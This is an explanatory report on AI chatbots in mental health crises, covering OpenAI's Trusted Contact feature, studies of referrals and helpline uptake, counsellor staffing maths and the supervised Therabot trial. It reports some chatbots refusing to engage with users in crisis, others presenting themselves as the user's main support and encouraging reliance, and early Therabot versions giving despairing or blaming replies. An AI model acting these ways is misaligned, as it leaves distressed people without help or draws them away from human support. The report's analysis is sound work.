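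This was an informal test with one new account. Lim also used ChatGPT's voice mode, and OpenAI later told NPR that Trusted Contact isn't available there yet. The chatbot might have answered a typed question better. But the sign-up process and the existing users' experience suggest that OpenAI was not promoting the feature widely. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. She added that ChatGPT may suggest Trusted Contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and serious distress in a typed conversation.

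By then it is late to set up the feature, because the contact has to accept before it works and someone in distress may not manage the steps. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the set-up simple but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University wanted OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

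In Whiteside's focus groups, people who attend her charity's peer support groups had asked for something similar, a person they could choose while they were thinking clearly. They already knew that talking to others could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade someone who had never told anybody about their suicidal thoughts and believed they were a burden. She thought the feature might help some users but wanted research on its effects before concluding that it saves lives.

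### What became of OpenAI's 2025 plans

Trusted Contact grew out of plans that OpenAI published in August 2025. One idea was to let users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases, and the company launched a version of this nine months later. Another was parental controls, which OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised within a month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* confirms that they arrived in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can now receive safety alerts.

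The most ambitious idea was a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute, though OpenAI warned that this would take time. The network would have come much closer to a live handover than anything in the company's later post on Trusted Contact. That post doesn't mention the network, and it isn't among the other safeguards that Raila described to NPR in September 2026. OpenAI does have a Global Physicians Network of more than 260 doctors, but describes it as a source of guidance on its products, not as a service for users.

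OpenAI also disclosed in the August 2025 post that people at the company were already reading some conversations. If the software detected that a user was planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to a small team trained on the company's usage policies. The team could ban the account, and OpenAI might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Trusted Contact has since extended human review to conversations about suicide, at least for adults who enrol, and this review can lead to a message to a friend.

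### What other companies' chatbots do

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All 17 suggested outside help, nearly always in the first reply and with the name of a specific service.

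The 17 models differed greatly in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended it after an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first, with an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines tested in two consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

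Some models stopped referring the user to help but still addressed the risk. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Ranking these products by referrals alone would therefore be misleading.

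Almost none of the chatbots tried to find out why the user was refusing. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 asked what was stopping them. A counsellor would normally want to know whether the user had had a bad experience with a helpline or was afraid that someone would overhear, because the answer affects what to suggest next.

The researchers tested the models through the API and without developers' instructions, so the results can't show whether a company's own app adds an alert or a handover. The scripted user also refused in the same words every time, so its replies were less varied than a real user's. Still, referral was the only outside help the models themselves could offer in this test, and its value depends on whether people act on it.

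### How many people take up an offer of help

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month, and 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. Fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024). These people had chosen to visit a suicide prevention site, so the figure is discouraging for anyone designing a chatbot that shows a helpline number to people who came to talk about something else.

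Van der Burgt and colleagues tried to raise this figure in a randomised trial. They recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not very likely to contact the helpline, and asked each why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a standard message, while the others read one that addressed the reason they had given, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Everyone who reached the end could click one button to leave or another to go to the helpline.

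The tailored message did not increase the number of people who chose the helpline. Among people who finished, 33.1% of those who read it clicked through, compared with 35.7% of those who read the standard text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than a third of participants dropped out before finishing. If none of the dropouts clicked, the rates among everyone in the trial fall to 20% and 24%. People who read the tailored message rated themselves as slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but because the helpline is anonymous, nobody could check whether they did.

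Both groups still clicked far more often than ordinary visitors opened the contact page. One possible reason is that the trial put the choice in front of them, while ordinary visitors had to go to another page. The trial didn't test this explanation, and its volunteers may also have differed from other visitors. A service could test the explanation cheaply by comparing replies that give a helpline number in the text with replies that have two buttons underneath.

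Referral by a person seems to work better, at least for people who have already asked for help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, describes a study of the American national lifeline in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care went on to use it. But these callers had already overcome the reluctance that keeps many chatbot users from calling.

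The suggestion may also work better if it names somebody the user knows. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of respondents had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but those who saw it more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional afterwards. In contrast, the odds of having contacted a trusted person about doubled with each step up in how often respondents reported seeing suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer. These are correlations based on people's recollections, however, and someone with close friends is more likely both to mention them to a chatbot and to call one of them later.

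Low uptake can undo much of the benefit of a good detector. Suppose 1,000 people need a counsellor, the detector identifies 85% of them, and 35% of those accept the offer, which is roughly the share who clicked in the Dutch trial. About 300 people would then accept. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 95% would add about 35 people, while raising acceptance to 50% with the original detector would add about 130.

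The 35% is only a stand-in, because clicking a helpline link is different from agreeing to let a counsellor into a chat already under way. More people might agree to that, since the counsellor would have the context and the user would not have to go anywhere. But some might leave when they learned that a person would read what they had written. None of these studies measured either response, although an operator with a live handover could count both from its logs.

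### Why people choose a chatbot in a crisis

Some people use a chatbot because nobody else is available, and others because it isn't a person. In the survey by Ajmani and Nguyen, 33% of respondents feared that people would judge them, 32% had no access to a professional or a peer at that moment, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. More than half had never tried a helpline.

In the larger survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, fear of being a burden was even more common. About 62% gave it as a reason for turning to AI, compared with 31% who couldn't afford professional support and 29% who couldn't get it soon enough. When respondents had to choose their most important reason, 49% chose one about other people's reactions and 19% chose an obstacle such as cost or waiting. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so the survey probably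 under-represents people who can't get care.

Fear of being judged or of being a burden probably helps explain why people are divided about being handed over to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to someone disclosing suicidal thoughts. Immediately connecting the user to a human came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. If people had ranked the options at random, about 17% would have put it in each place. The most popular response was to acknowledge what the user had written and then show crisis resources.

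People at greater risk were less keen on being referred or handed over. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated a score from −3, for someone who ranks all three ways of continuing the conversation highest, to +3, for someone who ranks the three kinds of referral or handover highest. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people with some, and +0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk. The last group had almost no preference either way on average, so a service can't assume that they will refuse, but it will probably have to persuade more of them than a survey of the general public would suggest.

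Ajmani and Nguyen propose that the chatbot should not only give a phone number but also help the user think of one person to contact and practise what to say. Their survey offers some support for this. After talking to a chatbot, 20% of respondents sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% tried a coping exercise. One person, whom the paper describes as having reached "a desperate state", became calm enough to call a therapist in the morning.

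None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to sleep. But only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so a suicide helpline may not have been the obvious choice for many of the others. Ajmani and Nguyen recruited people who had chosen to use AI, and most of them were satisfied with it. The study had no comparison group, so some of those who contacted a person might have done so without the chatbot, perhaps sooner.

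### Whether the chatbot should keep talking

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies have designed their chatbots to protect the company from lawsuits. When a user appears to be in crisis, these chatbots refuse to engage and show a standard helpline message. Kaveladze and colleagues consider this unacceptable because some users have nobody else to talk to at that moment. A teenager disclosing distress for the first time may also take the message as a rejection and not try again with anyone.

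Kaveladze and colleagues would model chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders with basic training in suicide prevention. A community helper asks directly about suicide, listens, and helps the person decide what kind of help they could realistically use. A chatbot in this role might help the user write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. Kaveladze and colleagues want regulators to protect companies from some liability if the companies' products follow agreed guidelines.

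A chatbot that keeps talking may delay help. If the student feels a little better after each message, she has less reason to call anyone. The chatbot can't go to her if she gets worse during the night, whereas a worried community helper can stay with someone until help arrives. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge that users may come to rely too heavily on a chatbot that seems to understand them, and they want stricter safeguards for younger children. Their article is a proposal and doesn't test such a chatbot. Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains community helpers.

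Recent evidence supports parts of both positions. Outright refusal to engage was uncommon among the 17 chatbots tested in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Apart from the three that persisted longest with referrals, the chatbots offered to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies to users who refused a referral. But they also differed from community helpers, who try to bring in other people. The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support.

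In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot more often encouraged them to keep talking to it were somewhat more likely to use AI in place of human support. The correlation was weak and may arise because people with little human support talk to chatbots more.

The disagreement is partly about what users would do if the chatbot ended the conversation. Another twenty minutes with a careful chatbot may be a gain for someone who would otherwise close the app and call nobody, but it is a loss for someone who would have woken a sister. A service can't tell from a single message which of these a user would do, which is a good reason for the chatbot to ask about obstacles before giving up on a referral. A live handover would avoid much of the dilemma, because the chatbot could keep talking until a counsellor joined.

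### Privacy and the fear of police

Some people have practical reasons for not telling a professional about their crisis. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21% were afraid of what might happen if they did. One respondent cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she were admitted to hospital. In the Dutch trial, about 11% said their main reason for not contacting the helpline was fear that others would find out.

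Privacy promises should be specific. A service misleads users if it tells them their chats are confidential and then shows one to a counsellor, but if it promises never to involve anyone, it may be unable to act when a user is in immediate danger. Respondents to Varadarajan and colleagues rated openness about the limits of privacy as more important than emotional warmth, which suggests that many people would accept a clear explanation. Services should explain who may read the chat and whether staff would ever call the police.

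OpenAI's published statements leave users uncertain whether it would involve the police in an emergency. In August 2025 the company wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, which leaves it free to change the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted ChatGPT with human therapists, who may have a duty to report that a patient is in danger. According to the Trusted Contact help page, OpenAI may share information related to trusted contacts with authorities where the law requires it or where necessary to protect safety.

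The consequences of disclosure also vary by country. Ajmani and Nguyen note that suicide-related acts carry legal penalties in some places, and that leaked crisis data could harm a person's job prospects or access to benefits even in the United States. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, not training AI models on crisis conversations, and letting users control how long the service keeps their conversations. They concede that a conversation meant to prepare someone for human help may collect more data than a plain referral would, since it covers the user's friends, fears and past attempts to get help.

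Following this advice has drawbacks for a hybrid service. The counsellor who takes over needs enough of the transcript that the user doesn't have to start again, and anyone auditing the detector later needs conversations that it failed to flag. If users can delete their chats immediately, some of the missed cases will disappear before an auditor can find them.

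## Having enough counsellors to answer

Accepting the offer of a counsellor doesn't help a user if every counsellor is busy. In the earlier example, a service found and persuaded about 300 of the 1,000 people who needed a counsellor. If a fifth of those 300 close the app while they wait, about 240 reach one. This part of a hybrid service is expensive to improve because counsellors have to be on duty before anyone knows whether a user will need them.

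### Load and waiting time

Planners start from the offered load, which is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. If a chatbot hands over 12 conversations an hour and each keeps a counsellor busy for half an hour, the load is 12 × 0.5 = 6, so an average of six counsellors are busy at any moment. But six on duty would not be enough, because users arrive at uneven intervals. When several arrive at once, a queue forms, and six counsellors with no spare time on average can't clear it permanently.

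The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang studied the same problem in telephone exchanges. His formula, which planners call Erlang C, gives the chance that a new arrival has to wait. With *a* for the load and *c* for the number of counsellors:

Chance of waiting = B ÷ (F + B)

F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the smaller ones, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. F is proportional to the time when at least one counsellor is free, and B to the time when all are busy. The mean wait is the chance of waiting, multiplied by the length of a case and divided by *c* − *a*, the number of counsellors beyond the load. With eight counsellors, F is about 300 and B about 167, so 36% of users wait. The mean wait across all users is 0.36 × 30 ÷ 2, or about 5 minutes.

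| Counsellors on duty | Share of time each is idle | Users who wait at all | Users who wait over 5 minutes | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 61% | 52% | 18 minutes |
| 8 | 25% | 36% | 26% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 33% | 20% | 12% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 46 seconds |

With seven counsellors, the mean wait is longer than the average session on the Mental app, so many users would probably leave before anyone answered. Adding an eighth counsellor cuts the mean wait by 13 minutes, but adding a tenth cuts it by only a little over one minute. With ten, the mean is low because nine users in ten get an answer at once, but the rest still wait seven and a half minutes on average.

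The short wait depends on the counsellors' idle time. If a manager cut the team from ten to seven because everyone seemed to have spare time, the mean wait would rise more than twentyfold.

Keeping ten counsellors on duty day and night takes 1,680 hours a week. If each works 30 hours a week, the service needs 56 counsellors. Together they would take about 2,000 handovers a week, or 36 each, and each 30-minute conversation would use an average of 50 minutes of duty time.

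### Surges and people who leave

Most of the assumptions behind Erlang C don't hold for a crisis service. It assumes that users arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most conversations are short while a few are very long. It also assumes that any counsellor can take any case, that each counsellor handles one case at a time, and that nobody gives up waiting.

Demand rises in the evening, and a natural disaster or a well-known person's suicide can bring many people on the same day. Longer conversations have the same effect as extra arrivals. If handovers take 40 minutes instead of 30, the load in the example rises by a third, from 6 to 8, and the mean wait with ten counsellors rises about tenfold, from 46 seconds to about 8 minutes.

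The formula also overstates the problem because it assumes that nobody gives up waiting. With six counsellors and a load of 6, it predicts a queue that grows without limit, but in practice enough users leave for the others to get through. These departures make the mean wait misleading. Services usually calculate it from people who got an answer, so it can look tolerable when those facing the longest waits have hung up.

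A service should therefore publish how many people left before being answered as well as how long the others waited, and it should be read with care because the number who left depends on which calls are counted. KFF Health News' *When Suicidal Calls Come In, Who Answers?* reports that callers in Georgia abandoned 18% of calls after Carelon, the company that runs the state's crisis lines, dropped the subcontractor that handled staffing. The limit in the state's contract was 3%. The state then changed its definition to exclude people who hung up within 30 seconds and calls that went to backup centres, which lowered the figure without shortening anyone's wait.

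### Capacity at existing crisis lines

The fullest figures are for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, an American network of more than 200 centres that answer calls, texts and chats. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 19.1 million contacts reached the network between July 2022 and September 2025, and that monthly volume grew by about 90%. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

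| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Average length that month | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Offered load (calculated) | about 149 | about 147 | about 65 |
| Range of monthly average waits since July 2022 | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Lowest monthly answer rate | about 83% | about 82% | about 70% |

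Texts put almost as much load on the network as calls, although there are nearly four times as many calls. The load figure for texts overstates how many counsellors they need, because people pause between messages and some counsellors handle more than one conversation at once. A chatbot service should still plan from the text and chat columns, since its users will be typing.

The waits for texts and chats also vary far more. In June and July 2024, advertising and improvements to the text and chat systems brought in many more contacts, which lowered answer rates and lengthened waits. Answer rates fell again in the summer of 2025, when there were more texts and conversations were longer.

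Local coverage is very weak in some places, which national averages don't show. If nobody at a local centre answers a text or chat within about five minutes, it goes to a national backup centre. In September 2025 the median state with a local service answered 60% of its texts and 55% of its chats locally, and the lowest rate was about 6%. Service is better for calls. KBIA's *988 suicide hotline is getting more calls than ever* (2026) reports a national average wait of 34 seconds, though the manager of one Kansas centre aims for 20.

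Many centres are short of people, money or both. WXPR's *Despite bipartisan support, 988 Crisis Lifeline faces funding shortage* (2026) reports that demand in Wisconsin has exceeded every projection available to the organisation that runs the state's line. In July, the line answered just over 9,000 of about 11,200 calls. The California Peer-Run Warm Line, which takes calls from people who want to talk before they reach a crisis, had 250 staff and about 30,000 calls a month, or at most 120 per employee. The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* (2025) reported that the line was losing 80% of its state funding and planned to lay off 200 people, after which it expected to answer a fifth of its calls.

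Text services elsewhere publish less. Ireland's Text About It held 52,748 conversations in 2025, 9.4% more than the year before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Text helpline sees record number of struggling people make contact*, which doesn't give waiting times. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* doesn't give them either, but it states that the American charity received more texts from people in the United States in 2025 than in any earlier year.

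The cost of a contact is hard to estimate. GAO lists $1.14 billion in federal awards for running the network and building local capacity, or about $60 for each of the 19.1 million contacts. This is probably too low, because it leaves out state money and other grants and counts people who hung up before anyone answered. The awards and the contacts also cover different periods. For a rough comparison, the Iola Register's *Kansas’ crisis hotline demand grows* gives a $10 million cap on the state's 988 fund and between 2,487 and 3,796 contacts a month in 2025. If Kansas spent the whole $10 million on answering those contacts, each would cost between $220 and $335. The state may have spent less, or paid for other crisis services from the same fund, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

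### Ranking the queue by risk

A service that can't answer everyone at once can choose whom to answer first. Crisis Text Line triages people much as a hospital emergency department does. Its software estimates each person's risk from their first messages and moves those at highest risk to the front of the queue.

Ranking can greatly shorten the wait for the users placed first. In the example with seven counsellors, the mean wait was 18 minutes. If a quarter of users go ahead of the rest, their mean wait falls to about 3 minutes, while everyone else's rises to about 23. The mean across all users stays at 18 minutes because ranking adds no capacity.

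Ranking the queue helps less when most of it is urgent, which is likely if a chatbot hands over only its hardest conversations. If half of the users count as high risk, those users wait nearly 5 minutes and the others wait 32. A ranking can also be wrong. If the student had written only the remark about her parents, she could have been put in the slower group and waited longer than in an unranked queue. The software can limit the damage by moving people up as they wait and ranking them again after each new message.

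A chatbot can rank users by what they have already written, without adding a form. 988 asks people who open a chat a few questions before they reach a counsellor, including whether they are having thoughts of suicide. Officials told GAO that shortening this survey was one reason for the rise in contacts, which suggests that the questions had been putting some people off.

### Contacts that chatbots already send

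Referring a user to a helpline costs a chatbot company nothing, but someone at the helpline may then spend most of an hour on the conversation. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes how the company has made referral easier by showing local helplines that users can message with one click.

The clearest report of the effect comes from the Dutch helpline 113. Metro Nieuws' *113 Zelfmoordpreventie krijgt te veel doorverwijzingen van ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, since that summer, a growing number of callers had said ChatGPT sent them. Many had milder problems and no suicidal thoughts. The Dutch broadcaster NOS collected 11,000 ChatGPT responses and found that GPT-5 referred people to 113 far more often than older models did, partly at random, according to NL Times. 113 asked OpenAI to refine the advice, and the company replied that it had passed the feedback on.

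The helpline could neither predict nor prevent this surge, because it came from another organisation's software update. The surge can also hurt the people referred. Maryke Geerdink, 113's head of care, explained that her counsellors can't really help someone without suicidal thoughts, and that such a caller may decide their problem isn't important enough and stop looking for help.

Services in other countries describe something similar. In October 2026 the Irish youth organisation Spunout, which runs Text About It, reported a rise in young people arriving on a chatbot's advice. Casey (2026) writes in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* that they arrive more distressed and take longer to calm down. If so, each adds more to counsellors' workload than an ordinary contact. South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that callers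 to India's TeleMANAS helpline increasingly arrive after talking to a chatbot, and eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that survivors have contacted British abuse services after ChatGPT referred them.

None of these reports gives a count, and callers don't always explain how they found the helpline. In *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations*, Olson, Madeira and Zuromski (2026) examined comments about chatbots in more than 12,000 Crisis Text Line conversations from 2025. But someone who mentions a chatbot may have come on its advice, because it was useless, or for an unrelated reason. Officials told GAO that 988 had grown because of advertising, disasters and high-profile suicides, among other causes, and GAO's list doesn't include chatbots. Figures may improve if helplines follow Child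 Helpline International (2026), which advises child helplines to ask, where appropriate, whether a child has talked to an AI about the problem, and to record which one.

Chatbots may also reduce the number of contacts helplines receive. *Luxembourg's crisis service competes with ChatGPT* (Luxtoday, 2025) reports that the service, SOS Détresse, took about 3,700 calls and 900 letters in 2024, 50% less than the year before, as more people turned to AI. Its director also described a significant rise over recent years in calls about depression and suicidal thoughts. This pattern would fit with chatbots handling the less serious conversations, but an interview with one director can't establish that they caused it.

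Fewer than one in five Americans in crisis use 988, according to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026), so its use could grow a lot. A chatbot that persuaded even some of the others to call would help them, but only if a counsellor answered.

### Human review at the scale of ChatGPT

NPR estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm each week. If a trained person spent ten minutes reviewing one conversation for each of a million users, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours a week. That would require about 5,600 full-time reviewers working 30 hours a week, and more if they also had to review conversations flagged by mistake.

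Keeping waits short would take few extra reviewers. The load is about 990, and with a steady flow, some 1,025 reviewers on duty would keep the mean wait to a few seconds. That is only 3% more people than the load, whereas the small service in the first example needed ten counsellors for a load of 6. A target of up to an hour, like OpenAI's for Trusted Contact, would also let reviewers catch up after a busy spell.

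The difficulty is the amount of work. A load of 990 is nearly three times the load from all of 988's calls, texts and chats in September 2025, and it covers only reading the conversations. If one in ten of the million users then contacted a crisis line, that would be 100,000 contacts a week, compared with the roughly 157,000 that 988 handles. ChatGPT's users are spread around the world, so they would not all contact the same line, but many live in countries whose crisis lines are much smaller than 988.

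### When only the hard conversations are left

Counsellors can't work for long without breaks between cases, and the calculations so far don't include any. On an ordinary helpline, a conversation about suicide may come between one about exam stress and one about loneliness. If a chatbot handles the other two, the counsellor goes from one crisis to the next. In the staffing example, each of the 56 counsellors would take 36 handovers a week, nearly all of them conversations that the software had classified as too difficult for it to handle.

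Such a caseload could plausibly cause burnout (exhaustion and detachment after long strain at work) and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from hearing about other people's trauma). The direct evidence is weak, because the reports on crisis staffing describe lines that still take all kinds of calls. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed said even these lines had trouble recruiting and retaining staff, citing the stress, the pay and the round-the-clock hours. All the Kansas centres reported the same difficulty, especially with 12-hour shifts.

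One state told GAO that high turnover combined with slow recruitment and training affected how quickly its centres could answer. When a counsellor leaves, the others have less time between cases, which can make them more likely to leave too. At the California warm line, employees began to quit before the planned layoffs, and coordinators who normally trained new staff had to answer messages themselves. A 15-year-old who used the service noticed that replies had become slower, less personal and full of spelling mistakes.

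Trainees also lose the easier conversations they could learn from. A new counsellor can practise listening, pacing and ending a conversation with someone who is lonely or worried about work, where a clumsy sentence does little harm. If the chatbot takes all of these conversations, a trainee's first real one may be with someone who is suicidal. Role-play and simulated users can replace part of the lost practice. A service can also send some ordinary conversations to counsellors, which would give experienced staff some relief too, but would use up some of the time the chatbot saved.

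The effect on staff might be milder than this suggests. The 40% of idle time in the ten-person example lets counsellors recover between cases, if managers don't fill it with other tasks. Some false flags will be easy conversations, and software can help counsellors with hard ones. VU Amsterdam describes an AI assistant that Salim Salmi developed for 113's counsellors, who chose to use it mainly when they didn't know how to get through to someone. Their conversations were slightly shorter on average, but the counsellors reported little difference in their confidence that they could do the job.

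### Ways to shorten the wait

Pooling is the cheapest remedy because it needs no extra staff. Two services that each have eight counsellors and a load of 6 would both have a mean wait of about 5 minutes. If they shared all 16 counsellors, the wait would fall to about a minute and a half. A shared team of 17 would keep waits as short as two separate teams of ten. Small services gain the most from pooling. A service with a load of 1.5 would still need four counsellors on duty to keep the mean wait under a minute, and each would be idle for more than 60% of the time.

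988's backup centres are a pool of this kind, but their staff know less about local services. In the worst month, people whose texts went to the backup centres waited more than 21 minutes on average, because a nationwide surge overloads the pool along with everyone who depends on it. A pool also works only among counsellors who can take the same cases. The backup centres answer only in English, so contacts to 988's Spanish service stay in its own queue however long they wait. Chatbot companies that shared counsellors would also have to share transcripts, and users would have to agree to that.

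Volunteers cost less per hour, and some 988 centres use them. But they need training and supervision, may not want to work at one in the morning, and can leave at any time. NEDA's helpline relied mainly on volunteers and could not keep up. Taking only the conversations that are too hard for a chatbot would also be more demanding than volunteering on most helplines. A service would do better to give volunteers ordinary conversations and keep paid counsellors for handovers.

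Clinicians on call can cover rare peaks without sitting idle all night, but they are slower to respond. A clinician who takes ten minutes to wake up, log on and read the transcript may find that the user has gone. On-call clinicians are therefore better suited to advising a counsellor who is already in the conversation.

With call-backs, a service can move work from busy hours to quiet ones. Someone who is distressed but not in danger may be glad of a call the next morning. However, the service needs a phone number, which many people use a chatbot to avoid giving, and the user may not pick up. Call-backs are also unsuitable for anyone at immediate risk, who needs an answer straight away.

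More money would help with all of these. According to WXPR, some states have passed laws to fund 988 with fines on AI companies whose chatbots fail to refer people in crisis. But if the fines work, chatbots will refer more people and the companies will pay less, so this funding will shrink as contacts to 988 increase.

The remaining option is to limit how many people use the chatbot. If 1% of conversations end in a handover, the ten counsellors in the example can support about 1,200 conversations an hour. If use doubles, the load rises to 12, which is more than ten people can handle. The service could then put new users on a waiting list, or close at the hours when it has too few staff. This protects the promise of a counsellor for those who are admitted, but most of the people turned away would never have needed one, and some will go to a general-purpose chatbot that has no counsellors.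 The service could instead admit them and tell them, before they write anything, that no counsellor is available tonight. That is more honest than a queue nobody will reach the end of, though it is hard to know how someone in the student's position would take it.

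## Supervising every message

If a supervisor follows each conversation from the start, a difficult one doesn't have to wait in a queue. When the student writes that she has been thinking about suicide, a supervisor who has read her earlier messages can answer within seconds, unless another conversation needs them at that moment. The supervisor may also notice a bad chatbot reply that no detector would flag. But both benefits depend on the supervisor still paying attention after hundreds of replies that needed no correction.

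### Approving, reading afterwards and drafting

Suppose the student writes that her parents would be better off without her to worry about, and the chatbot drafts a reply that treats this as tiredness and suggests an early night. If a supervisor has to approve each reply before the software sends it, they can stop this one and ask her what she meant. However, she also has to wait for approval of every reply, including the good ones.

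If the supervisor reads replies after the software has sent them, the user gets an answer at once, but any correction comes later. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. An average session on the Mental app lasts about that long, so a supervisor who took the full 15 minutes would often find that the user had left.

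The same paper describes a compromise that researchers tried in simulations with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot. AMIE asked the patient questions, ended the conversation, and gave its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising physician. This can work in medicine because the advice comes at the end. In a conversation about distress, almost any reply can do harm, so there is no obvious point to bring in the supervisor.

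With a copilot, nothing reaches the student unless the counsellor sends it. The counsellor can also ignore the tool and write the reply from scratch, which is harder for someone approving a chatbot's replies in ten conversations at once.

### The Therabot trial

Of the 21 chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, Therabot had the fullest supervision, during a trial. Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing it in 2019, and they wanted people to watch it because of how earlier versions had behaved. According to *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, a version trained on posts from peer support groups produced despairing messages. The next version, trained on recordings of psychotherapy, tended to blame the user's parents. More than 100 people then spent three years writing example conversations for the version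 used in the trial.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four weeks.

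The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that average depression scores fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks in the Therabot group and by 4.22 points in the waiting-list group. The scores come from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The difference between the groups is about 3.7 points, while the usual threshold for a meaningful change in one patient is a fall of 5. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but this figure covers only the Therabot users, so it includes any improvement they would have made on a waiting list.

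Dartmouth also reports that anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Compared with the waiting list, the effects at four weeks were 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. At eight weeks they were 0.79 and 0.63. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot. On average, they sent 260 messages on 24 separate days and spent 6.18 hours on it. Staff supervised all of its replies and stepped in 28 times, 15 times because of a safety concern, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because of an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. About 100 people sent roughly 26,000 messages in total, so if Therabot wrote one reply to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

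Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how safety concerns were handled with Therabot. When a classifier detected signs of a crisis, the app flashed a button that connected the participant to emergency services or a crisis line. A member of the care team called or texted the participant, and Therabot kept talking in the meantime, even if the participant refused the call. Some alerts were false, for example when people mentioned thoughts of death but had no intention of acting on them.

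### When staff saw the replies

Accounts of the trial disagree on whether staff checked replies before or after participants received them. The Star reports that a person reviewed every message before it went out. The Mental Elf's summary of the published paper says trained staff supervised the replies "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. Hepburn also describes the team contacting people after the chatbot had sent something inappropriate.

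The second version is almost certainly right. A reviewer who stops a bad reply before it goes out doesn't need to correct it afterwards, so the 13 corrections make sense only if participants had already received the replies.

Approving replies before they were sent would also have changed the experience. On an average day of use, participants sent about 11 messages in roughly 15 minutes. If a reviewer had spent half a minute on each reply, the participant would have waited more than five minutes in total. Some participants wrote in the middle of the night, so a reviewer would have had to be awake then.

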